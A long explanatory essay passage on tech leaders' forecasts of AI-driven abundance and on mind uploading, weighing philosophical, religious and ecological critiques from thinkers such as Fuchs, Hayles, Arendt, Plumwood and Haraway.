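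Amodei is still very optimistic about biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that the field is mainly short of talent and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. Biologists would get 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

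The CRISPR example may make discovery look easier than it is. It is easy to see afterwards which neglected clue mattered, but researchers at the time face thousands that lead nowhere. Amodei does have an answer for clinical trials, which seem to set a firm limit on speed. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He adds that regulators approve very effective treatments much faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

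Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts more weight on machines that build machines. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he names intelligence and energy as the two things that have long limited human progress, and expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which would build chip plants and data centres. If their number doubled every year, a million robots would become more than a billion in ten years. As robots take over building data centres, Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall to near the cost of electricity.

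For prices to fall very far, robots have to extract the raw materials as well as do the final assembly. Suppose a chair factory's own wages make up 30 percent of the cost of a chair. Free robot labour in the factory could cut the price by 30 percent at most, because the factory would still pay for timber, tools, energy and land. But much of the cost of timber and tools is other people's wages. If robots also fell the trees and make the tools, most of that labour cost disappears too. The remaining costs are energy, raw materials and land, plus whatever the robots' owners choose to charge.

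Altman attaches two conditions to his forecast that people often leave out when they repeat it. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", we can "theoretically" have anything else. He wants developers first to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap and keep it from being concentrated in any one person, company or country.

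Elon Musk calls his version "sustainable abundance", a phrase Tesla adopted in its 2025 master plan. He expects humanoid robots to do so much work that jobs become optional, and says people will receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Such an income would require a political decision, since producing plenty of goods with robots does not entitle anyone to a share of them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Wired in 2025 that AI could bring "radical abundance" if all goes well. He hopes it will solve problems such as disease and energy supply, which he calls root-node problems because solving them makes many other advances possible. He is less definite about what life would be like after AGI arrives, saying on a World Economic Forum podcast that "we would be in uncharted territory", which is close to Vinge's view.

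The most detailed timetable comes from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, and the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross. Wissner-Gross summarises their 2026 book in *Solve Everything*, a piece in The Innermost Loop. Mathematics, code and physics come first, in 2026 and 2027. Chemistry, materials science and biology follow by 2031, and energy, climate, food and infrastructure by 2035. In each field, the plan is for people to agree on a measurable target and pay for results, so that money and computing power go to the problem, and then to reinvest the savings in the next problem.

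Diamandis and Wissner-Gross say the main obstacle is "The Muddle", their term for bureaucracy and institutions designed for scarcity. Amodei also complains about bureaucracy, but he lists it alongside physical limits that no reform can remove. If he is right about those limits, a good target and funding will not be enough to keep progress in a field such as biology on schedule.

All these forecasters have a commercial interest in what they predict. Amodei admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and gives this as one reason he had said little about those benefits before. In his later and much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage and doubts whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power it will bring.

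### How abundance connects with uploading

Some writers expect abundance to lead to uploading. If AI can do a century of neuroscience in a decade, it might produce the scanners, brain models and computers that uploading needs. *Solve Everything* makes a demonstration of human mind uploading one of fifteen "moonshots", and Ray Data Co's summary of the chapter lists it with brain–computer interfaces and a scientific theory of consciousness. The book argues that the attempt is valuable partly because solving the hardest problem in a field produces tools for the rest of it.

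Amodei shares the premise about faster neuroscience but does not draw the same conclusion. He thinks uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle" but faces technological and social challenges that "likely put it outside the 5-10 year window" after powerful AI arrives. He estimates that this window will contain 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in neuroscience. He must therefore think either that uploading would take unaided scientists even longer, or that extra intelligence cannot quickly remove some of the obstacles. Wissner-Gross, by contrast, said in March 2026 that mind migration to the cloud was 5 to 10 years away, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026).

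Wissner-Gross has a stake in the answer. He co-founded Eon Systems, which has connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body and hopes to emulate a human brain. He also wants uploads for a different reason. In the interview, he complained that almost all of the trillions of dollars going into AI infrastructure were for artificial minds, and said he wanted biological minds in the cloud too. Eon's home page gives the company's purpose in its title, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. In this view, abundance creates a problem because machines do all the useful work, and uploading is an answer because it lets people take part in that work by becoming machines.

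Vinge had a similar hope in 1993, when he wrote that the best we could ask for was that "humans themselves would become their own successors". He looked mainly to close links between people and computers, which he thought might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is a related idea. But an upload that merely matched the original person would be no more useful to an economy of superhuman machines than that person. It would have to be enhanced, perhaps a great deal, to contribute much.

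Altman's position on uploading is less clear. He expects many people to go on living much as they do now, but writes that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'" and that "the merge happens slowly". The remark about plugging in directly follows one about high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces, whose users would still have living brains, so it is not a forecast of uploading. But MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Altman had joined the waiting list of Nectome, a brain-preservation start-up, and quoted him as saying he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

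Similarly, Musk has promoted the brain implants made by his company Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with AI. At a presentation in 2020, he suggested that people might one day store their memories and download them into a new body or a robot. But his case for sustainable abundance depends on robots and energy, and does not require implants or stored memories.

Amodei also describes abundance without uploading. He gives "uploaded minds" as an example of the science-fiction tone that he thinks stops people from taking the subject seriously. His forecasts for medicine also weaken one of the main motives for uploading. He suggests that if people lived to 150, medicine might by then be improving fast enough to keep them alive for as long as they wished, though he does not guarantee that biology allows it. They could still die in accidents and would have no backups, but they would not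 have to risk their lives on the assumption that a copy would be the same person.

Uploading could also be a cause of the abundance rather than a result of it. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that the ability to copy human minds could cause an explosion in productivity, because the number of skilled workers would no longer depend on births and schooling. For this to happen, uploading would have to arrive before other kinds of AI made human-like workers unnecessary, but the company leaders expect it to arrive afterwards.

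### What people would do after want has ended

Altman is not very worried that people will run out of things to do. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hopes we would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now. The comparison shows that people can find new work when old work disappears. It is less reassuring if machines can do the new work better too, although Altman thinks people will keep an advantage because they care about other people and not much about machines.

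Amodei considers meaning separately from income. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys swimming and video games although neither has any economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. He finds it harder to say how people would support themselves once AI became better and cheaper at everything, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

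Nick Bostrom examines the question at much greater length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that AI has turned out safe, that people govern themselves well, and that they have nearly every technology that physics allows. Paid work is then unnecessary, but Bostrom thinks people could adapt by learning to use their leisure well. The deeper difficulty is that almost all other effort would be unnecessary too, including the effort people put into most leisure, which also has a practical purpose. People exercise to become fit, study to gain knowledge and shop to find things they like. In Bostrom's solved world, a drug could make them fit, a machine could put the knowledge into their brains, and an AI could choose their purchases better than they could.

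Bostrom replies that much of what makes life good would survive. People could still feel pleasure, and their experience could be far richer than ours. They could do things for their own sake and adopt goals that only their own effort can achieve. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in is no help. Other people and tradition would also supply some purposes. If your friend wants you to write her a poem yourself, no AI can do it for you. Whether such goals would be enough depends on what a person values. Someone who cares about their work because others need it may find games a poor substitute.

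People could presumably also alter their minds so that they never felt bored. Bostrom distinguishes this from having an interesting life, since a person could be content to repeat the same day for ever. The difference matters most to anyone who hopes to live for thousands of years, as an upload might. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would after that long seem "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". The mind would have to keep growing to avoid this, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it had been.

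## The case for embodied life

Moravec could dismiss the body as "mere jelly" because he thought a person was a pattern that any suitable machine could continue. His critics think the body does far more than carry the pattern. They make three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. A mind cannot exist without a living body.
2. A mind could exist without a living body, but it would be a different and poorer mind.
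3. Treating the body as replaceable harms people now, whether or not anyone ever uploads a mind.

Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others. If hormones shape people's moods, an upload without hormones would probably not feel the same as a person does, but it might still feel something. Someone who expects uploading to work perfectly could still believe that contempt for the body does harm today.

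### How information lost its body

When the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles read *Mind Children*, she was astonished that someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind might leave its body and continue unchanged in another medium. She then noticed how many other people believed it. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she tried to explain the belief by telling the story of "how information lost its body".

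Much of that story concerns a definition. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon proposed measuring the information in a message by how improbable the message is. A message with probability p carries

I = −log₂ p bits.

The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half, so it carries one bit, whether someone speaks it, prints it or sends it by telegraph. Shannon left the medium and the meaning of a message out of his measure of information because a telephone engineer needs to know only how much a line can carry. Hayles argues that scientists who met in the 1940s and 1950s to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, then applied this idea to living things. People came to imagine information as flowing unchanged between bodies and machines, which made it easy to imagine a person as information too.

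Hayles's history shows that the separation of information from matter began as a convenience for engineers, not as a discovery about minds. It does not show that applying the separation to minds is a mistake, since a true idea can have an accidental origin. Advocates of uploading also don't have to believe that information can exist without any physical form. In *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, Bojan Žalec (2025) points out that they need the mind to be independent only of any particular kind of material. Most of them are materialists, although he calls their view a kind of dualism because it makes the mind separable from the matter it is in. But Hayles does establish that advocates cannot get this separability from information theory and need evidence about minds.

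### Whether a mind needs a living body

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues in *In Defense of the Human Person* (2019) that uploading is "impossible in principle". He starts from the German distinction between *Körper*, the body as an object that a surgeon can operate on, and *Leib*, the lived body through which a person sees, moves and feels. The lived body is also the point from which a person judges where everything else is. Žalec, drawing on the philosopher Edith Stein, explains that other things can be near or far, but your own lived body is always "here". Fuchs regards the lived body and the physical body as two aspects of one process, the life of the organism. If he is right, nobody can divide a person into a mind and the equipment that carries it.

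Fuchs then makes two arguments against uploading. The first is that a scan can copy only information, and information has meaning only for a subject. Being aware of the world is not information, so no amount of data from a brain would include the person who was aware. He borrows the term "information idealism" from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller for the belief that a mind is pure form and can move from one body to another while remaining identical.

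This is a good argument against the view that a stored scan is a mind, but few advocates of uploading hold that view. They say that a mind would exist when a computer ran the copied processes, just as a living brain has experiences that a preserved one lacks. Žalec, who also rejects uploading, concedes that Fuchs's critique fails against this position. He cites Chalmers's observation that metabolism constantly replaces the body's material without noticeably affecting experience. Chalmers concludes that organisation matters more than material. However, metabolism replaces molecules with others of the same kinds, so the observation doesn't show that silicon would work as well.

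Fuchs also argues that the brain alone does not produce the mind. He describes the brain as a "mediating organ" that takes part in continuous loops with the rest of the body, which regulate things like temperature and hormone levels and give rise to a background feeling of being alive. It also takes part in loops of sensing and moving that pass through the environment. Brain damage impairs the mind because the brain is necessary for these loops, but in Fuchs's view this doesn't show that the mind is located in the brain. He adds that no computer algorithm could simulate the loops. Žalec's summary of Fuchs's book *In Defence of the Human Being* (2021) includes a similar argument, that a mind without a body would lose its individuality and become a mere simulation of consciousness.

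Whether the argument succeeds depends on how the mind depends on the body. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro distinguishes three hypotheses within embodied cognition, the research field on which Fuchs relies:

| Hypothesis | What it claims | What it would mean for uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | The body an organism has shapes the concepts it can form | A mind with another body might come to think differently |
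| Replacement | Direct interaction between body and environment does much of the work usually credited to models in the head | Copying the brain alone would leave out much of what produces intelligent behaviour |
| Constitution | Things outside the brain are literally parts of the mind | Copying the brain alone would copy only part of the mind |

Even the constitution hypothesis is not enough to support Fuchs's argument. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark defended a version of it in 1998, arguing that objects such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. If lifeless objects can be part of a mind, then a mind can extend beyond the brain without being made entirely of living tissue.

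To rule out uploading altogether, Fuchs must therefore show that life itself is essential to consciousness. Žalec supports him by pointing out that every conscious being we know of is a living organism. That is a reason to doubt uploading, though we have had little chance to observe anything else. Biological naturalism, the claim that only living matter can be conscious, depends more on arguments about consciousness than on facts about what bodies do.

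### What the body contributes to a mind

The facts about bodies much better support the claim that a mind without one would be different. Through interoception, the brain constantly senses the body's internal state, including the heartbeat, the lungs and the fullness of the stomach. The vagus nerve, for example, connects the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem. The neurologist Antonio Damasio believes that the self begins with what he calls the "proto-self", a set of patterns in the brain that map the state of the body from moment to moment. Fuchs gives the example of dozing in warm sunshine without thinking. You are still aware of yourself, and he traces this awareness to processes involving the whole organism.

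The body also affects the mind through chemical signals. Cells in the stomach release ghrelin, a hormone that acts on the brain to make people hungry. An underactive thyroid gland can leave someone depressed and slow to think, and tablets that replace the missing hormone often help. This suggests that the mind depends on the signal that reaches the brain rather than on the gland itself. But an upload would receive only a number representing the hormone, so the thyroid example can't settle whether a computed signal is enough.

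In *¿Es realmente accesorio el cuerpo?* (2020), Mikel Ostiz Blanco distinguishes remembering that you learned to ride a bicycle from being able to ride one. He doubts that anyone could transfer skills like riding a bicycle, playing the piano or using a fork to a computer that lacked the nerves, muscles and bones they were built around. He has a similar doubt about emotions, and wonders whether a person could feel the same way even in someone else's living body.

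The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that the body also influences abstract thought, because many abstract concepts grow out of bodily ones. People speak of a warm welcome because affection often comes with physical warmth, and of rising prices because they have seen the level go up when someone pours more water into a glass. An upload would presumably keep the concepts it already had, much as people who become deaf as adults usually keep their speech. But it might form new ones that embodied people would find hard to follow. Living people already form new concepts from physical experience on a small scale, as when a gesture on a phone screen gave them the phrase "swipe left".

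The historian Michael Bess uses such facts to argue that an upload would not be recognisably human. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* he lists what a machine would have to reproduce, including hormones, pain, hunger, disease and memory lapses. It would also need a human social world, with parents, friends, enemies and work. Bess allows that a machine without these things might have some sort of consciousness, so his claim differs from Fuchs's.

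### The simulated body

Most advocates reply that an upload could have a body. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a mind restored in a new medium would still need a body, because so many human thoughts concern bodily wants, and he imagined an improved virtual one. Bostrom has also suggested simulated bodies, which would let uploads have the same sensations as people with ordinary bodies. When the model of the brain sent a command to move, the program would calculate how the simulated limbs responded and what the senses would detect, then send the resulting sensory signals back to the model. It could do the same for the heart, the gut and the glands.

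Brain emulation researchers already accept part of the critics' point. Zanichelli and colleagues treat embodiment as part of the task, and count hormones and neuropeptides (small molecules that neurons use as signals) among the inputs an emulated brain would need. They leave open whether an emulation would have to cover the whole body. Researchers have built models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body. But most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond, and these chemicals are even harder to track than electrical activity. Nobody has yet come close to giving a model of a human brain the bodily signals that a real one receives.

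A simulated body might not need to be very detailed. Žalec reports a calculation, made for a discussion of teleportation, that sending all the data in a human body over a 6G network would take 700,000 times the age of the universe. This would be a serious problem if an upload needed a copy of every part of its body, but a much simpler model might do if the upload needed only the right signals at the right times. How much simpler is an empirical question, as is how much detail to copy from the brain.

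Bess answers advocates who promise a faithful body. If the machine reproduced all the limits of human life, the upload would be a person much like the rest of us, and he wonders why anyone would bother. If it removed those limits, the result would no longer be human. He grants that a faithful copy could still be more durable and could be restored after an accident. Those advantages might be a dying person's whole reason for uploading.

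His dilemma also assumes that someone who loses the normal features of human life stops being human. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and nobody doubts that they are human. People with severe spinal injuries can lose most feeling below the neck and remain themselves. But their glands still release hormones and their vagus nerves still work, so these cases show that a mind can lose some of the body's signals, but not that it could lose all of them.

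Brains are also good at adapting to unusual bodies. In one experiment, people who watch someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling identical strokes on their own hidden hand often begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Clark describes the self as "a constantly negotiable collection of resources" that can include artificial parts. Žalec draws the opposite lesson from research on how people tell their own bodies apart from other things. He argues that this ability requires a model of the body, and that changing what the mind runs on would break the sense of being the same person. Yet the brain may hold much of that model itself. Amputees often feel pain in a limb they no longer have, which Žalec cites as evidence that the lived body is not the same as the physical one. This suggests that a copied brain might bring a sense of its old body with it, and could be in great distress if the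 new body did not match.

A simulated body is therefore a much better reply to the claim that an upload's life would be poorer than it is to Fuchs, who would say that a simulated organism is no more alive than a simulated brain. Even as a reply to the first claim, it concerns only what someone could build. An upload made cheaply or too early might still have a miserable body, or none.

### Mortality and dependence

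Some critics object to what uploading would take away even if it worked. Fuchs writes that having one mortal body is "the price to pay" for experiencing real existence, with its freedom and constraints. Hayles hopes for a way of living with information technology that accepts finitude as part of being human and gives up the fantasy of immortality without a body.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued for this in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*. Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has lived for 342 years by taking an elixir, the last 300 at the age of 42. She has become bored and cold, and refuses to take the elixir again. Williams reasons, much as Vinge later did, that a person with a settled character would eventually run out of things to care about. If her character changed enough for her to find new things to care about, she might have no reason to regard that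 future life as her own. The argument is weaker against people who just want much more time, since it doesn't show when the boredom would begin. An upload could presumably also choose to stop living.

Another argument concerns care. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people learn to reason about what is good through relationships that begin in dependence. Everyone starts life unable to survive alone, and most people need care again through illness or old age. On this view, a society of minds that never needed feeding or nursing would lose more than discomfort. It would lose one of the main ways in which people learn what they owe each other. (Human lives also depend on other species, which uploading would affect too.)

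Uploads would still depend on other people, or machines, to supply their electricity, repair their hardware and protect their backups. An upload whose host could switch it off or copy it without permission might be more vulnerable than a hospital patient. The real loss would be mutual, bodily care, in which a person who needs help today may give it later.

Advocates find it hard to listen to praise of mortality from people who are not dying. *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, by Omari Edwards, describes a festival debate in which the transhumanist politician Zoltan Istvan called death "a technical problem" and invited the audience to think of someone they had lost. The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín replied that transhumanism was "a death cult" that wants to extinguish the human condition. General remarks about the value of finitude are a weak answer to Istvan. Most people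 who think mortality gives life its shape would still take antibiotics, so they need to explain why ending one disease after another is good but ending death would not be. Their best attempt is probably the argument that an endless life would become boring.

### Religious critics

Fuchs compares uploading to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers saw the body as a trap the spirit had to escape. The comparison fits Moravec, who expected uploads to need a body only until they got used to life without one, but it fits Kurzweil's idea of a virtual body less well.

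*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis, makes a similar complaint. It teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, so the body is not a shell with a soul stored inside. Human intelligence, it says, grows through a lifetime of sensing, feeling and dealing with other people, whereas an AI system is trained on data. The note accuses both transhumanists and posthumanists of seeing the body mainly as an obstacle, when it is part of who a person is. It uses "posthumanists" for those who expect technology to change people so much that they may no longer be human.

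The Vatican cannot agree with Fuchs that a mind is impossible without a living body, because Catholics believe that the soul survives death. The note quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that separation from the body is contrary to the soul's nature, and says only that the spirit does not exercise its "normal mode of knowledge" without a body. The Vatican's position is closer to the claim that a mind without a body would be diminished, and it also holds that human dignity belongs to the body as well as the soul.

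Christians also expect to be transformed. Paul's first letter to the Corinthians describes resurrected bodies that will never decay, so a Christian can't easily object to uploading just because it would change the body beyond recognition. The International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians that advises the Vatican on doctrine, addresses this problem in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). It accepts that the desire to "go beyond" oneself is part of human nature, and quotes Dante's word *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human. But it distinguishes being open to something higher from replacing or suppressing the human, and believes that people reach the higher state through God's grace, not technology. It calls the search for immortality in this world "both naive and arrogant". It also warns against resigning ourselves to every limitation, so it doesn't oppose medicine.

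A reader who doesn't believe in grace has little reason to accept this distinction. Religious scholars have criticised the Vatican's approach too. AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* argues that *Antiqua et Nova* needs to engage further with what science has learned about the human person and with how developers are building AI.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is more concerned with what AI is doing to people now. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, the church's response to the conditions of industrial workers. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel and warns that it could concentrate power and turn people into data points.

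### Whether the idea itself does harm

The claim that these visions do harm now doesn't depend on whether uploading is possible. Thomas argues that the idea of enhancement requires people to rank bodies and abilities, which can lead to exclusion and discrimination. He adds that transhumanists prefer goals they can measure, such as lifespan or intelligence test scores, and say much less about wellbeing. Disabled people have particular reason to worry if engineers and investors treat one type of body as normal and all others as faults to correct.

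Transhumanists answer with the principle of morphological freedom, under which each person has the right to alter their body or leave it alone. They can say that they want more kinds of embodiment, and that it is their critics who treat one kind of body as the proper one. The transhumanist artist Natasha Vita-More, for example, makes the body central to her designs for future humans. Someone with constant pain or a muscle-wasting disease may want another body without despising the one they have. Others with the same condition may not want to change, and under the principle they would have the right to stay as they are.

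Thomas thinks this answer puts too much weight on individual choice. If everyone is free to enhance themselves, others can blame those who refuse for whatever they suffer as a result. A worker whose colleagues had all improved their memories would have a legal right to decline, but might still lose the job. This problem is as much about work and power as about bodies, and laws could reduce it.

Istvan believes that accepting death also does harm. During his 2016 presidential campaign, he raised $26,100 for a coffin-shaped "Immortality Bus" and drove it from San Francisco to Washington, arguing that old convictions about death were holding back medical research. Thomas and Istvan both assume that ideas about the body affect how people treat one another. The remarks that critics quote from transhumanist books and Istvan's slogans don't show how large the effect is. History clearly shows the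 danger of ranking bodies, but that danger existed long before anyone proposed uploading.

### Who approves of uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge a fictional scientist who transfers his consciousness to a machine. Participants who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about moral purity, condemned the act more strongly. Participants were more likely to approve if they knew more about science fiction, were anxious about death, or condemned suicide. The last two findings suggest that these participants saw uploading as a way of staying alive.

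Ostiz Blanco reports that opposition in the study was mainly to the act of transferring consciousness out of oneself. This fits the critics' belief that many people feel attached to their bodies, but it doesn't show that the attachment is wise. Disgust can be a response to a real loss or to something unfamiliar, and the approval of science fiction readers may reflect careful thought or habit. The participants were also judging a story in which the transfer worked, so their answers are weak evidence of how many people would accept the procedure for themselves if there were a real chance of failure.

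## The case for ecological interdependence

A living body depends on other living things. Plants make the oxygen it breathes, other organisms become its food, and gut bacteria digest some of what it eats. Because of this dependence, ecological critics of uploading deny that a person is a pattern that someone could separate from other life. They think the wish to do so comes from a habit of ranking mind above nature, which is much older than computers.

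The case for ecological interdependence includes factual claims, such as that a mind needs other organisms to work properly, and claims about value, such as that a forest would still matter if nobody needed it. Advocates of uploading could refute the factual claims without refuting the claims about value.

### The wish to escape the earth

In 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that no event was more important, and she was struck by how people welcomed it. An American reporter expressed relief at the first "step toward escape from men's imprisonment to the earth". Arendt wrote that Christians had called the earth a vale of tears and philosophers had called the body a prison for the soul, but nobody before had thought of the earth as a prison for human bodies.

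Arendt saw the same wish in attempts to create life in a test tube, to breed superior people from frozen germ cells, and to extend life far beyond a hundred years. People surround themselves with things they have made, but they did not make life itself, which connects them to every other organism. She thought scientists were trying to cut this last tie. The future man they promised would exchange human existence as he had received it, "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", for something he had made himself.

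Uploading would cut the tie more completely than anything on Arendt's list. She also described modern people as fleeing from the earth into the universe and from the world into the self. Moravec's upload, which beams itself to a neutron star, would flee into the universe, and an upload in a virtual paradise would flee into the self. In the book's first chapter, she predicts that "thought as we know it" would no longer make sense if people emigrated to another planet, where they would have to make all the conditions of their lives. Astronauts who spend months on a space station seem to think much as they did before, though they grew up on earth and expect to return.

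Arendt did not rule out the exchange. She had no doubt that people would be able to make it, and she called the choice "a political question of the first order", too important to leave to professional scientists or professional politicians. She gave no test for telling the rebellion she distrusted from ordinary medicine, so critics who use her prologue against uploading have to supply their own.

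She was equally wary of abundance. She expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades, which proved far too soon. She thought this would leave "a society of laborers without labor", because people no longer knew what else to do with their lives. Earlier societies had at least an aristocracy that practised other activities, but modern people, she thought, see even a president's office as a job.

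### Reason ranked above nature

In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood explained how the ranking of mind above nature works. She accepted the distinction between the two but objected to turning it into a dualism, in which people treat one side as superior and deny that it depends on the other. They rely on the lower side's work but treat it as background. They exaggerate the differences, so that whatever humans share with animals stops counting as properly human. They also describe the lower side by what it lacks, treat its members as all alike, and value it only as a means. Plumwood found the same pattern in how men had described women and how colonisers had described the people they ruled. She traced it to Plato, whose Socrates welcomes death because it will free his soul from his body.

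Bernal's remark that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" on the brain overlooks the fact that the brain would starve without the body. Thomas sees Francis Bacon, who in 1626 imagined a scientific utopia devoted to "the enlarging of the bounds of human empire", as a forerunner of transhumanism. The philosopher Max More has proposed replacing the Christian calendar with one that starts from the year of Bacon's *Novum Organum*. Thomas thinks transhumanists share Bacon's confidence that nature, including human nature, is simple enough for reason to conquer.

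In 1985 a crocodile seized Plumwood in a river in northern Australia and dragged her under three times before she escaped, which gave her an unusual reason to think about dependence. She later wrote about the shock of finding that she was food, and argued that people deny that they are food even in death, by burying their bodies in strong coffins that keep other animals out. Uploading would take this denial as far as it can go, because no animal could eat an upload.

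In *Environmental Culture* (2002), Plumwood argued that people make worse ecological decisions when they are remote from the consequences. A manager who lives far from a polluted river doesn't drink from it and may never hear about the damage. Uploads could be even more remote. They wouldn't breathe the air or eat the fish, and they might notice a dying ecosystem only if it interfered with their power supply. But people already use satellites and sensors to monitor forests they will never visit, and an upload that cared could read the same data.

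Advocates, most of whom are materialists, can also object that they are not dualists. This answers the charge that they believe in a separate soul, but it doesn't fully answer Plumwood, who was more concerned with how the mind is ranked against everything else than with what it is made of. Someone can believe that the mind is entirely physical and still think that everything outside it is worth keeping only while it is useful.

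Critics can reject the ranking without rejecting machines. Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, made her name in 1985 with an essay that presented the cyborg as a hopeful figure. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), she objects both to faith that technology will rescue people from ecological damage and to despair that it is too late to act. She proposes instead "sympoiesis", or making-with, the idea that no organism makes itself because each develops with others. The book ends with a story about five generations of people named Camille, who carry monarch butterfly genes and devote their lives to helping the species survive.

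Camille's people alter human bodies as boldly as many transhumanists want to, so Haraway cannot object to enhancement itself. Her characters use it to become more involved with other species, while Moravec's uploads use it to need them less. The difference is in purpose, so the same laboratory techniques could serve either one.

Hayles's earlier book traced how people came to think of information as separate from any physical body. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she defines cognition broadly, as any process that interprets information in a context that gives it meaning. By this definition, a bacterium swimming towards food and many computer systems are cognitive, but a falling rock is not. She blames much ecological damage on the belief that humans are uniquely intelligent and entitled to rule. She wants people to see themselves as living in symbiosis with other organisms and with machines.

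Hayles can therefore reject uploading without thinking less of computers. In her view, a computer deals with the world in its own way, different from an animal's, and she sees no reason to treat it as an empty container for a human mind. Her definition of cognition leaves open whether a computer feels anything, because she separates cognition from consciousness.

Thomas discusses Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska's prediction that future politics will divide between "Up" (technological optimists who favour bold action) and "Down" (cautious environmentalists). Thomas thinks this is too simple. Haraway and Hayles don't fit on either side, because they welcome both bacteria and AI as partners.

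### Organisms as communities

Haraway draws on biologists who argue that no animal is an individual in the usual sense. In *A Symbiotic View of Life*, Gilbert, Sapp and Tauber (2012) examine six definitions of an individual, based on anatomy, development, physiology, genetics, immunity and evolution, and conclude that animals meet none of them. They describe each animal as a "holobiont", a host together with the microbes that persistently live in and on it.

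The mealybug is a good example of ecological interdependence. This small insect has a bacterium living inside its cells and a second bacterium living inside the first. To make the amino acid phenylalanine, the inner bacterium supplies three enzymes, the outer one supplies five, and the insect supplies the last. None of the three could complete the process alone. Mammals also need microbes to develop normally. Mice raised without microbes have too few blood vessels in the gut and a weak immune system. Human milk contains sugars that a newborn can't digest but that feed helpful bacteria in its gut.

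Gilbert and colleagues also repeat an incorrect estimate that 90 percent of the cells in a human body are bacterial. In *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) estimate that a 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria, weighing about 0.2 kilograms in total, and 30 trillion human cells. According to *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, the older figure came from a rough calculation in the 1970s that assumed bacteria were equally dense throughout the gut, when most live in the colon. The correction barely weakens the argument, which depends on what microbes do rather than how many there are.

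The claim about evolution is much more doubtful. In *The Hologenome Concept*, Moran and Sloan (2015) accept that natural selection sometimes acts on a host and its microbes together but argue that biologists shouldn't assume it does. A microbe can be useful to its host without having evolved to help it, just as a tree can shelter a bird without having evolved to do so.

### What microbes show about minds

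In *How the microbiome challenges our concept of self*, Rees, Bosch and Douglas (2018) try to extend the claim that no body is an individual to minds. In rodents, changes to gut microbes go along with changes in thinking, social behaviour and responses to stress. These are close to the traits by which people recognise one another, so Rees, Bosch and Douglas conclude that microbes not only influence the human self but help to constitute it.

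Parke, Calcott and O'Malley (2018), in *A cautionary note for claims about the microbiome's impact on the "self"*, reply that this confuses several meanings of "self". A court may use DNA to identify who committed a crime and then excuse her because she was "not herself" at the time, without contradiction, because the two judgments concern different kinds of self. Similarly, a discovery about which cells make up a body needn't change the self that a person experiences. They add that many microbes are inactive or only passing through, and so are about as much a part of a human as fleas are.

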